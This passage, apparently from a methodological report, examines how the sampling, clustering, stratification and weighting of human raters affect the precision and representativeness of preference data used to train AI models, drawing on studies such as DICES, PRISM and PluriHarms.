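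Pairwise preferences may cluster less than these ratings. A strict rater calls many conversations unsafe, but the strictness cancels out in a comparison if it applies equally to both answers. The DICES design also exaggerates differences in strictness, because a conversation counted as unsafe if the rater objected to it on any one of 16 or more safety questions. In addition, the raters were chosen to be diverse, and the conversations came from people trying to provoke the chatbot. Still, ρ may not be small for a contested trait such as caution.

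The crossed model also assumes independent residuals, which may not hold when people with similar backgrounds react alike to a particular prompt. In one DICES conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot responded cheerfully. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% judged the exchange unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. A rater's general strictness cannot explain a reaction to one subject, so a developer who uses the simple formula will overestimate precision on such items.

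Ignoring clustering can also create apparent differences between groups. Maurer and colleagues reanalysed POPQUORN, in which 262 people made about 13,000 judgments of how offensive comments were. An earlier study had found that judgments varied with raters' demographic traits, but its model had no term for the individual rater. When Maurer and colleagues added one, no overall effect of any demographic trait remained. Their method shrinks small effects towards zero, so this does not prove that the groups agree. But a comparison of age groups depends on 262 people, and treating the 13,000 judgments as independent makes chance differences look convincing.

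### More raters or more items?

A developer with a fixed budget can ask several people to judge each item or spread the judgments over more items. Studies disagree about which is better. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) compared the two approaches at 15 combinations of dataset and budget. Spreading labels across items did better in all 15, with a statistically significant difference in 14. A second opinion on an item improved predictions of how other people would label it, but a third helped much less.

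Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) often found the opposite in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They resampled real ratings to simulate two AI models, one that matched the human raters and one with 30% of the ratings randomly changed. They then looked for the smallest number of ratings needed to reliably tell the models apart. For a measure based on the full spread of opinion on each DICES conversation, 1,000 ratings were enough, and 40 ratings per conversation worked best. When the simulation tracked the same raters across conversations, the best number rose to 100 per conversation.

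Accounting for who gave each rating also raised the total number of ratings needed. In a dataset of toxic comments, where the same people rated batches of 20 comments, several measures needed 2,500 ratings instead of 500. When the researchers changed only 20% of the DICES ratings, a comparison of majority verdicts needed 25,000 ratings if they ignored who gave each one, and more than 50,000 if they took it into account.

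Much of the disagreement between these studies disappears once the number of people is separated from the number of ratings per item. In the DICES simulation that tracks raters, every selected person rates every selected conversation, so 100 ratings per conversation means 100 people. With one rating per conversation, a single person would have rated everything. Adding ratings per item therefore helps partly because it adds people. In the toxic comments data, where different batches had different raters, one rating per comment was best for comparing majority verdicts.

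The crossed formula leads to the same conclusion, because it includes the numbers of raters, prompts and comparisons but not the number of ratings per prompt. To estimate an average preference, a developer should use many people and many prompts, but can have just one person judge each prompt. Repeated ratings are needed to learn how opinion divides on a particular item, since one person's choice cannot show whether people disagree about it.

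A developer could do both. For example, 1,000 raters could each make eight comparisons on prompts that nobody else sees and two on prompts from a shared set of 20. This would cover 8,020 prompts and give 100 judgments on each shared one, enough to estimate its split to within about ten percentage points. For developers who cannot afford many ratings, Homan and colleagues recommend giving each rater fewer items and having more people rate each item.

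Recruiting and training people costs money, so one comparison per rater is rarely the cheapest design. If recruiting a rater costs as much as F comparisons, the most precise design for a given budget has

comparisons per rater = √(F × (1 − ρ) / ρ)

when prompts are plentiful. With F = 20, this gives about 19 comparisons per rater if ρ is 0.05 and 9 if ρ is 0.2. Suppose the budget would pay for 40,000 comparisons if recruitment were free. The developer could hire 1,000 people for 20 comparisons each, which gives an effective sample size of about 10,300 with ρ = 0.05. Hiring 40 people and having each make 980 comparisons costs the same but gives an effective sample size of only 785.

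Kirk and colleagues drew random groups from PRISM's participants and found that groups of 100 were too small to rank the top ten models consistently. Each of the ten had a roughly similar chance of coming out as the favourite. Smaller groups were also more likely to choose a model that the wider population liked less.

### Vendors and working conditions

Raters can themselves be clustered. People who work for the same labelling company may share instructions, software, managers and schedules, and often live in the same region. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply Kish's formula to 1,000 raters in groups of 200, each making one comparison. If ρ within a group is 0.1, the design effect is 20.9 and the 1,000 people provide as much information as about 48 independent raters. With five groups, the effective sample size cannot exceed 5/0.1 = 50,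 so hiring more people into the same groups would barely increase it.

Even a small correlation among raters from the same company matters when there are few companies. HelpSteer3-Preference recruited over 6,400 people through two companies. If differences between companies accounted for 1% of the variance in some preference, the effective sample size for that preference could not exceed 200, however many raters took part. This calculation is simplified because it treats the two companies as a random draw from all those the developer might have hired.

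Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are particularly concerned with stress. They suggest that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. Suppose 20% of comparisons come from these raters, and the strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a validating answer. The recorded share for that answer then rises by three points, and adding more raters under the same conditions does not reduce the shift. On an evenly divided item, this changes the fitted score gap by 0.12. If the developer then optimises with τ = 0.1, the validating answer becomes about 3.3 times as common as the alternative.

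This is a hypothesis, and most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderators and safety labellers, not from people who compare answers. The values of ρ in these examples are also illustrative. In September 2026, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk wrote that nobody had directly measured the intraclass correlation among preference raters.

A developer that uses several companies could make this measurement without much difficulty. It could assign the same prompts at random to raters from each company, code their choices by traits such as caution or emotional validation, and estimate how much of the variance lies between companies and how much between individuals. If it also recorded the time of each choice, it could see whether preferences drift during a shift or change across a company after new instructions. Outside researchers can already estimate the variance between individuals in PRISM,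 because the released data include an anonymous identifier for each participant.

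## Stratification, quotas and weighting in a small sample

A developer who can afford only a few hundred raters can still control the mix of people among them. Stratification sets the number of raters from each group before recruitment, and weighting corrects the balance afterwards. Both methods rely on observable traits, such as age or education, so they work only as well as those traits predict what people prefer.

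### Dividing the sample between groups

Proportional allocation gives each stratum the same share of the sample as it has of the population:

raters from stratum h = n × Wₕ

where n is the total number of raters and Wₕ is the stratum's share of the population. *Chapter 3 Stratification*, part of an online text on sampling, gives the variance of the resulting estimate, which includes only the variation within strata. Differences between strata drop out because the sample can no longer contain too many young people or too few by chance. If the strata explain a share R² of the variance in opinion, and the sample is a small part of the population, then

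variance = (1 − R²) × σ² / n

In the earlier population, half the people are under 40, and 80% of the younger half and 30% of the older half choose A. Age explains about 25% of the variance in opinion (R²), so 100 stratified raters give as precise an estimate as 134 drawn at random. Few traits divide people so sharply. When two groups are the same size and the population as a whole is evenly divided, R² is the square of the difference between the shares of each group choosing A.

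| Gap between the two groups | Share of variance explained | Random raters that 100 stratified raters are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1% | 101 |
| 20 points | 4% | 104 |
| 50 points | 25% | 133 |

Even gaps between groups that look large explain little of the variance in ratings. In a population split equally between Black and White raters, the 34-point difference over "the lynching tree" in DICES would account for only about 12% of it.

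Neyman's 1934 paper also led to a second way of dividing the sample. Zuev (2013) states the theorem in a lecture: for a fixed number of raters, the most precise estimate comes from

raters from stratum h = n × Wₕσₕ / Σ Wⱼσⱼ

where σₕ is the standard deviation of opinion within the stratum. A group gets more raters if it is large or if its members disagree with one another. Suppose 90% of a population belongs to a majority that splits 95–5 on some item, and the other 10% belongs to a minority that splits 50–50. Out of 1,000 raters, proportional allocation takes 100 from the minority and Neyman allocation takes 203. The first sample is worth about 1,270 random raters and the second about 1,420.

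Neyman allocation usually gains less than this on contested items. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no opinion is 0.5 for an even split and 0.46 for a 70–30 split, so when every group is divided, the sample sizes are close to those from proportional allocation. The developer also has to know the standard deviations in advance, and they differ from prompt to prompt, so an allocation that suits questions about religion may work poorly for questions about tone.

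### How much demographic traits explain

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, used raters' recorded traits to predict how they had labelled texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony. Across ten sets of labels, the traits explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance (R²) in a model that allowed each text its own average. The same kind of analysis explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election.

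The election figure is weak evidence about demographics, because that survey also recorded political attitudes and behaviour. Seven of the ten label datasets recorded only basic traits such as age and gender. The label figures, on the other hand, include variance between texts, which no choice of raters could reduce. With that variance excluded, the traits explain roughly 1% to 15% of the disagreement among people judging the same text. At 15%, 100 stratified raters would give about the same precision as 118 unstratified ones.

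Hu and Collier's regression captures general tendencies, such as older people finding everything more toxic, but it would miss a group that reacts strongly to one subject. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) used a more flexible method, training the language model Llama 3 8B to predict about 147,000 individual labels from 2,614 people across five tasks. Along with the text, some versions received the rater's age, gender, race and education, and others received the rater's identification number.

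For people whose other labels were in the training data, the demographic details helped the model somewhat and the identification number helped it much more. Giving the model both was no better than giving it the number alone. For people whose labels were not in the training data, the demographic details made almost no difference. Orlikowski and colleagues traced the gains from demographic details to raters with a unique combination of traits, whose description worked like an identification number. Almost no one in a target population has labels in the training data, so the result for new people matters more here.

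Preference data give a similar result. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, predicted which of two answers PRISM participants would score higher. Their basic model was right 65.8% of the time without any information about the participant. Adding participants' demographics and experience with language models lowered accuracy by 0.55 percentage points, while a better general model raised it by 1.11. Chen and colleagues found stable differences between people, especially in how much they rewarded longer answers, but demographics did not help predict these differences. Since the answers in PRISM differ mostly in style and tone, this test does not show whether demographics matter more when the answers express different values.

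In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on many different subsets of the same raters. Raters' traits were only modestly informative in PRISM. In Community Alignment, though, the models did much worse on comparisons by people with at most a secondary education when those comparisons were not in the training data. Nearly all these people were recruited in a second round, which the dataset's makers added to reach less educated raters. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in English proficiency or in the topics discussed, so either education itself or the way these people joined could explain why other raters' choices were a poor guide to theirs.

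### What quotas can and cannot fix

A trait that explains little of the variance can still bias an estimate. If two age groups differ by 20 points and the pool is 80% young while the population is half young, the raw estimate is off by six points. A quota on age removes that error completely, but it cannot remove bias from selection within each age group.

In the evenly divided population described earlier, 4% of A's supporters and 6% of B's take part, so A's recorded share is 40%. Suppose half the population is under 40, and 60% of that half prefer A, compared with 40% of older people. If supporters of each option take part at the same rates in both age groups, exact age quotas raise A's recorded share only to 40.4%. Age explains 4% of the variance in opinion here, and the quotas remove about the same share of the bias.

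Census quotas are therefore a weak proxy for values. They usefully prevent any age group or region from being badly under-represented, but they give little reason to believe that the young people in the sample think like other young people. A developer could do better by setting quotas on traits closer to the opinions in question. For example, it could ask raters a few questions from a national survey on religion or trust in institutions, then select raters so that the distribution of their answers matches the survey's. This would not guarantee a representative sample either, because raters' traits still left about 90% or more of the variance unexplained in the three label datasets that did record attitudes.

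### Weights and their cost

If the sample is already collected, the developer can use post-stratification, which gives each rater in stratum h the weight

weight = share of the population in h / share of the sample in h

The weights of 0.625 for younger raters and 2.5 for older ones in the first example came from this formula. Weights reduce bias but increase chance error, because the result now depends more heavily on a few people. Kish's measure of the cost, which Sarig and colleagues build into their software, is

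design effect of weighting = n Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)² = 1 + CV²

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. For the 80 younger and 20 older raters this is 1.56, so 100 people are worth 64. Kish's formula assumes that the weights have nothing to do with opinion. Age explains a quarter of opinion in this example, so weighting by age also brings some of the benefit of stratification, and the true figure is about 79.

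In a small sample the cure can be worse than the bias. Ignoring any benefit of stratification, a weighted estimate is more accurate on average only if

bias² > CV² × σ² / n

The table applies this to the same pool, which is 80% young, when the population is half young and evenly divided. The last column gives the number of independent raters, each making one comparison.

| Gap between age groups | Bias without weights | Weighting helps with more than |
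|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1.5 points | 625 raters |
| 10 points | 3 points | 156 raters |
| 20 points | 6 points | 39 raters |

A developer with 100 raters should weight only on one or two traits that clearly divide opinion, because each additional trait makes the estimates less precise, whether or not it reduces bias.

The precision lost to weighting also depends on which groups are scarce. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the population but only 10 of 1,000 raters. Each of the ten needs a weight of 10, and the weighted sample is only as precise as 550 equally weighted raters. If the developer had instead recruited 200 of the 1,000 raters from the minority, twice its share, each would have a weight of 0.5 and the sample would be as precise as 941. Recruiting too many people from a small group and weighting them down loses much less precision than recruiting too few and weighting them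 up. It also lets the developer learn the minority's preferences from 200 people instead of ten.

Weighting on several traits at once soon produces groups with only one or two raters, who then get very large weights. Raking avoids this by matching each trait separately. The software adjusts the weights to match the population by gender, then by age, then by education, and repeats the cycle until all the totals fit. Raking needs only the population totals for each trait, which official statistics usually provide. But the weighted sample can match the population on gender and on age and still have the wrong proportion of young women, so Sarig and colleagues advise against relying on raked weights for subgroups. Capping the largest weights is another remedy, which reduces chance error but also removes some of the correction.

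### Copying the scarce raters' labels

A survey researcher applies weights to an average, but a developer has to build them into a trained model. The simplest way is to duplicate the judgments of under-represented raters in the training data. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested this on classifiers for offensive language and hate speech.

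They started from 3,000 tweets and used 12 real labels for each, which gave the share of people who found it offensive. They then invented two types of rater. Type A was less likely than average to call any tweet offensive, by a margin that the researchers varied from 5 to 30 percentage points, and type B was more likely by the same margin. The imaginary population was half A and half B. From it the researchers built four training sets:

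| Training set | Labels per tweet from type A | Labels per tweet from type B |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced, smaller | 6 | 3 |
| Unbalanced, larger | 9 | 3 |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice |

In the smaller unbalanced set, type A supplies two-thirds of the labels and type B one-third. The post-stratification weights are 0.5/0.667 = 0.75 for A and 0.5/0.333 = 1.5 for B. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so PAIR uses each A label once and each B label twice. By Kish's formula, these weights have a design effect of 1.125. The adjusted set has 12 labels per tweet, but they carry about as much information as eight independent ones.

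The researchers trained a small language model, RoBERTa, five times on each set and tested it on 500 other tweets. They measured calibration as the average gap between the model's predicted probability that a tweet was offensive and the share of people who had labelled it offensive. They also computed the F1 score, a common measure of accuracy on yes-or-no decisions.

For offensive language, training on the unbalanced sets made calibration worse, and the harm grew with the difference between the two types. The model trained on the adjusted set was about as well calibrated as the one trained on representative data. F1 scores, however, were nearly the same for all four sets.

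Arithmetic explains the difference. With twice as many A labels as B labels, the recorded share falls short of the true one by a third of the margin between the average rater and each type. At the largest margin tested, the shortfall is ten points, so a tweet that 80% of people find offensive appears to offend 70%. This is a calibration error, but it doesn't change the yes-or-no verdict. The verdict changes only for tweets with a true share between 50% and 60%.

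Reward models have the same weakness. Developers usually test them on how often they pick the answer that people preferred, and a model that learns a 60–40 split when the population is split 70–30 still picks the majority's answer. Optimisation magnifies errors in the gap between the two answers' scores, so an unrepresentative pool can considerably change the behaviour of the model being trained without lowering the reward model's accuracy.

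The results for hate speech were weaker. Raters applied that label in only about 17% of cases, and the adjustment improved neither calibration nor F1. At some margins, the representative data produced the worst calibration. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of the label and to how they simulated the raters, since many type A raters had no chance of seeing hate speech in a given tweet. When they repeated the analysis on tweets that had divided the original raters fairly evenly, the adjustment helped with hate speech too.

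This was a favourable test for weighting because the simulated raters differed only by type, apart from chance, and the researchers weighted by type. Real developers do not know which trait divides opinion on a given prompt, and the traits they can observe explain only a small part of the disagreement.

### A lottery over panels

Citizens' assemblies often choose their members by sortition, a lottery with quotas that make the result resemble the public. Sana and colleagues chose their panel of 145 PRISM raters this way and call the method Democratic Preference Optimization, or DemPO. To match US adults, they set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, and each category could deviate by up to a tenth of its target. PRISM's raters could not fill a larger panel under these rules.

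Many panels of 145 raters can satisfy the quotas. An algorithm called LEXIMIN gives each of these panels a probability of being drawn. It makes the lowest chance of selection for any rater as high as the quotas permit, then does the same for the next lowest, and so on. Raters with the same quota traits have the same chance of selection.

If a pool has eight younger raters and two older ones, and the lottery must draw two of each, both older raters are on every panel. Their inclusion probability is therefore 1, while each younger rater's is 0.25. The ten probabilities add up to four, the size of the panel.

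Sana and colleagues trained models in two ways. The Hard Panel method draws one panel and uses only its members' comparisons, counting each member equally. The Soft Panel method keeps every rater and weights each one by his or her inclusion probability, πᵢ. Write Lᵢ for the average loss on rater i's comparisons and k for the size of the panel. A panel's loss is the average of Lᵢ over its members. Rater i belongs to a share πᵢ of the panels the lottery would draw, so over many draws

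expected panel loss = (1/k) × Σ πᵢLᵢ

The πᵢ add up to k, so the right-hand side is exactly the weighted average that the Soft Panel method minimises. The soft weights in the pool of ten, 0.25 and 1, have the same one-to-four ratio as the weights of 0.625 and 2.5 for the 80 younger and 20 older raters, so soft weighting is post-stratification in this simple case.

### The test against a public constitution

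To compare the trained models, Sana and colleagues needed a standard that did not come from PRISM. They used a constitution, a list of principles for an AI model, that Huang and colleagues had drawn up with members of the public. About 1,000 American adults, broadly representative by age, gender, income and region, had proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The resulting constitution had 75 clauses.

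GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote 40 questions for each clause. Five versions of Llama 3.1 8B answered all 3,000 questions, and GPT-5.2 ranked the five answers to each by how well they followed the clause. It ranked them five times, with the answers in a different order each time. Each model's score below is the average number of the other four models it ranked above. The number of passes is estimated from the size of each dataset and the number of training steps.

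| Training data | Raters | Pairs | Passes through the data | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | about 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | about 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| All raters, no weights | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | – | – | – | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons, the model trained on the panel of 145 beat the one trained on all 1,394 raters in 61.8% of judgments, despite having a tenth of the data. The ranking was the same for two smaller Llama models, although the differences were smaller. On its face, this is the best evidence so far that a small, representative set can replace a much larger one.

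The Soft Panel result casts doubt on that reading. If the panel's balance were responsible, weighting all the raters to the same balance should have worked about as well, since it has the same expected loss and draws on far more people. But the Soft Panel model beat the unweighted one in only 52.0% of judgments. Some of that small advantage may come from the soft method giving each rater equal influence before applying the weights, whereas the unweighted method gives each comparison equal influence.

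Repetition more likely explains much of the gap. Sana and colleagues gave every model 3,538 training steps, so a model with less data saw each pair more often. The scores in the table rise with the number of passes. Because the smaller datasets had changed the models more, the researchers retrained those two models with fewer steps until the changes were equal in size, and the order stayed the same. But by the same estimate, the Hard Panel model still made about 12 passes and the US model about seven, compared with two for the others. All of them started from a version of Llama that had not yet been trained to hold a conversation, so repeated examples could have improved its answers for reasons unrelated to anyone's values.

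Sana and colleagues also trained on only one sampled panel. Their 95% interval for the 61.8%, from 60.2% to 63.4%, reflects variation in the judge's rankings, not how much the result would change with a different 145 people. They did not report a comparison with 145 raters chosen without quotas, which would have separated the effect of balance from the effect of size. Training on several panels of each kind, for the same number of passes, would address both gaps with fairly few resources.

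GPT-5.2 wrote the questions and judged the answers. Its five rankings for each question agreed well, which shows that it was consistent, but not that the Americans who voted on the clauses would have agreed with it. Voting also tends to favour principles that most people accept, so success on this test is weak evidence about contested items.

The panel's quotas were meant for Americans, but only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States, while 27 were in the United Kingdom and the rest were elsewhere. A married British graduate could fill a place meant for a married American graduate. The panel still beat PRISM's own US sample in 57.6% of judgments against an American constitution. Either shared demographics matter more than nationality, which would be surprising given how little demographics predict, or something other than representation produced the result.

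### Training on one group at a time

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether the make-up of the rater pool changes a model in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They avoided unequal data by taking the same number of ratings from each group they compared. Their 1,095 participants in the US and Germany each rated five answers to prompts about gender, on scales for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness.

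They then trained seven language models separately on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. Answers from models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 points lower for toxicity, on a 100-point scale, than answers from models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness scores by about 5 points, as did training on White instead of Black participants' ratings. Each effect appeared only in the quality that the group had rated.

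The composition of the pool therefore has a modest effect. Agreement within each group was also low, so a model trained on the conservative group, for example, learned from the ratings of people who often disagreed with one another. For toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

How the researchers combined conflicting ratings made a larger difference than whose ratings they used. Compared with no training, keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 24 points, averaging the ratings by 23 and taking the majority verdict by 16. Keeping only the answers on which all raters agreed reduced it by 4. Part of the difference between methods comes from the amount of data, since raters agreed completely on only about 15% of the answers. But the amount of data does not explain why averaging did better than taking the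 majority verdict, because both methods give at most one rating per answer.

Ali and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score the trained models' answers, and its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time. They also treated lower toxicity as better, which is a developer's goal rather than a measure of how well a model represents anybody. Their results show that different raters produce different models, but not which mixture of raters would match a population.

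### Groups with nobody in the sample

The weights in this section can only change how much each collected judgment counts. If a group makes up 10% of the population and none of the sample, its weight is 0.10 divided by zero, which is undefined, and the group has no judgments to weight. Weighting therefore requires what survey researchers call positivity, which means that every kind of person in the target population must have some chance of being in the sample. Sarig and colleagues give the example of a survey about North America that interviews people only in the United States, whose answers can't be weighted to represent Canadians no matter how much is known about the respondents.

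When a group has no respondents, weighting software will usually still produce an estimate. Suppose 60% of one group, 40% of a second and 10% of a third prefer A, and the groups make up 45%, 45% and 10% of the population. The true share is 46%. If nobody from the third group takes part, rescaling the weights of the other two gives 50%, which assumes that the missing people would answer like the average of everyone else. Merging the third group with the second, because the two seem similar, gives 49%. The data cannot show whether either assumption is right.

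A panel can fill its quotas and still have such gaps. A panel of 100 could be half under 40 and half religious, matching the population, yet consist of 50 young secular people and 50 older religious ones. It would include no young religious people. The quotas for the DemPO panel apply to one trait at a time, so they allow the same kind of gap. They also set no limits for people who answered "Other" or "Prefer not to say".

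A group can also be missing by chance. A random sample of 145 people has a 23% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population. The lottery is fair to such a group over many draws, but a developer may train on only one panel. Soft weighting is safer here because it keeps every pool member who has any chance of selection. The only remedy for people who never joined the pool is to recruit some of them.

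## Whether a recorded answer expresses anyone's values

Recruitment and weighting determine how much each person's answers count, but they cannot help if an answer doesn't express a value. A rater who has to choose between two responses will usually pick one, even if the difference means nothing to them, and the dataset records that choice the same way it records a firm conviction.

### Non-attitudes, constructed preferences and differing readings

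A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion. The idea comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, were only weakly correlated. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found an example in PRISM. When a participant typed "Hello", the model replied with a greeting and an offer of help. The participant scored this same reply 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, and it is hard to think of a value that would produce all three scores.

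A constructed preference is one that a person works out on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. Another PRISM participant asked whether Kanye West was a good role model and scored the model's noncommittal answer 87 once and 54 another time. The answer may have seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Both reactions could reflect something the participant cares about, but which one enters the data may depend on chance.

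Raters can also understand the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. If a developer asks which of two replies to a grieving user is more helpful, the first rater may choose an explanation of funeral arrangements and the second a message of sympathy, even if they agree about what the user needs. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the way to handle a disagreement depends on its cause. A developer should preserve a difference in values but rewrite a question that people understand differently.

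People can interpret the same question differently and each apply their own interpretation consistently, so asking the same person twice does not reveal this problem. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two model responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again in reverse order, their ratings never changed by more than one point. But different raters agreed only weakly about similarity of meaning, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33.

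### Consistency checks on two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable ratings in PRISM, meaning cases where a participant scored nearly identical material at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 136 cases among 683 candidate pairs, or 20%. This probably overstates the problem, because only 65 of the 136 involved the same answer, and only 44 of those 65 came from the same model. In the other 71, participants gave different scores to different answers, as PRISM asked them to. They also report that the typical participant was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs, but that figure may have the same flaw.

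The researchers classified 25 of the 44 exact repeats as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, and one as a real but unsettled view. The other four looked like mistakes, such as a score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the user's words. The classification relied partly on the subject of the conversation, which helps explain why all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like came out as non-attitudes. Only four of the 44 concerned contested values, and the researchers classified none of those as non-attitudes. Erratic scores for greetings add noise to a dataset, but they are weak evidence about how people answer on contested items.

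In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 raters scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of prompts that they judged to be the same request in different words.

| Request | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where bank executives studied | 5% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
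| How to reverse-engineer an app | 22% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| How to override a reactor's safety systems | 24% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

Many raters changed their scores on the app question, but the changes cancelled out and the averages are almost equal. On the reactor question the averages differ by 15 points, so the wording shifted scores in one direction, and collecting more ratings would not remove the difference. Raters may have had a reason to score the two wordings differently, since the first asked for steps that involved "ignoring alarms", which could sound more reckless. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

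### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues then gave each PluriHarms rater an inconsistency score. Language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy. For every theme in which a rater had scored at least five prompts, the researchers calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected if the same number of that rater's scores were drawn at random

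A ratio well below 1 means that the rater scores prompts on the same theme similarly, and a ratio near 1 means that the theme makes no difference to the scores. Most raters averaged below 1, with no clear break between good and bad raters. When the researchers split the raters at the median, the more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. They report that removing the less consistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by over 13 points.

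The real effects are probably smaller. The 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves, so dropping one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The flips come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters and took their majority verdict. According to the paper's appendix, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when all five came from the more consistent half, but it changed on 11 when all five came from the less consistent half. Some verdicts therefore change just because different people are voting, and a comparison with randomly chosen halves would have shown how many.

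The ratio can also penalise careful raters. Suppose a theme contains five prompts about self-harm. One rater scores them all at 90, which gives a ratio of zero. Another gives 30 to the three prompts from people trying to prevent harm and 90 to the other two. If half of this rater's scores elsewhere are 30 and half are 90, their ratio is about 1.2, which is worse than random, even though they followed a clear rule. This may partly explain why stricter raters appear more consistent.

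A filter based on this ratio would mostly remove permissive raters, so it would change the balance of values in the dataset much as an agreement filter does. It could also remove some demographic groups more than others. Among 97 raters, Ghafouri and colleagues found that traits such as age, race and politics predicted the ratio too poorly to be useful for screening, but even a weak predictor can make a filter uneven. Women's ratios were an estimated 0.044 higher than men's, and the standard deviation between raters was only about 0.09. If that estimate is right and the ratios follow a bell curve, removing the less consistent half would exclude roughly 60% of women and 40% of men. The estimate has a standard error of 0.024, so the true difference could be close to zero, but a developer should check whom a filter removes before using it.

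The researchers themselves say it is unknown whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency produces better reward models.

### What a wavering choice can reveal

Someone who picks answer A three times out of four has a weak preference for A, and a reward model can learn from it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences. They object to treating every unstable answer this way, because some people have no preference and others are reacting to irrelevant features such as wording.

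*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of how stable such choices are. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same answer 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected from random choices. Agreement was 74% where they had first called an answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

Very different kinds of rater could produce the 68% agreement, and a single retest is not enough to distinguish them. If everyone picks their favourite 80% of the time, two choices agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If 36% of choices are fixed and the other 64% are coin flips, the probability is also 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68.

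When raters with no opinion answer at random, they pull the recorded split towards 50–50. If 70% of people with an opinion prefer A but 64% of raters answer at random, A's recorded share is 57%, and the score gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.29, though A still ranks first. Mistaking indifference for disagreement is a greater danger. If half the raters have no opinion and all the others prefer A, the recorded split is 75–25, and a developer who wants to protect minority values might protect a preference for B that nobody holds.

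The retest study tested models only on the "much better" choices, which gives a clearer signal but loses information about close calls. Even 59% agreement is what we would expect if people leaned towards one answer by about 71 to 29.

Averages over many choices can be much more stable than individual choices. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its human judgments into random halves and compared the results. The reliability was about 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement. But both halves were collected with the same instructions and screens, so any distortion these caused would appear in both.

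### How the task changes the answer

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) measured distortions of this kind by randomly assigning 917 people to one of five screen layouts for judging whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. Each layout covered the same 3,000 tweets, with three judgments per tweet.

| Layout | Judged offensive | Judged hate speech |
|---|---|---|
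| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Separate screens for each tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Separate screens for each tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

People were randomly assigned to layouts and labeled the same tweets, so the layout itself must have caused most of these differences. Kern and colleagues then trained classifiers on each set of labels. The single screen produced the least accurate classifiers for offensive language, at 77% compared with 79–80% for the others. They suspect it is also the most common design, because it needs the fewest clicks. The classifiers were small by today's standards, and the labels were yes-or-no judgments rather than comparisons. But developers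 who collect comparisons also have to decide how to arrange the answers and what to ask first.

Later studies found related effects. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), an extra step designed to draw on raters' lived experience raised the average harm rating from 2.78 to 3.12 and made the labels more varied. One rater in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that a run of highly subjective texts made the next ones seem more objective. Showing each rater the items in a different random order, as that project did, prevents order effects from consistently skewing the ratings of particular items, though it adds noise.

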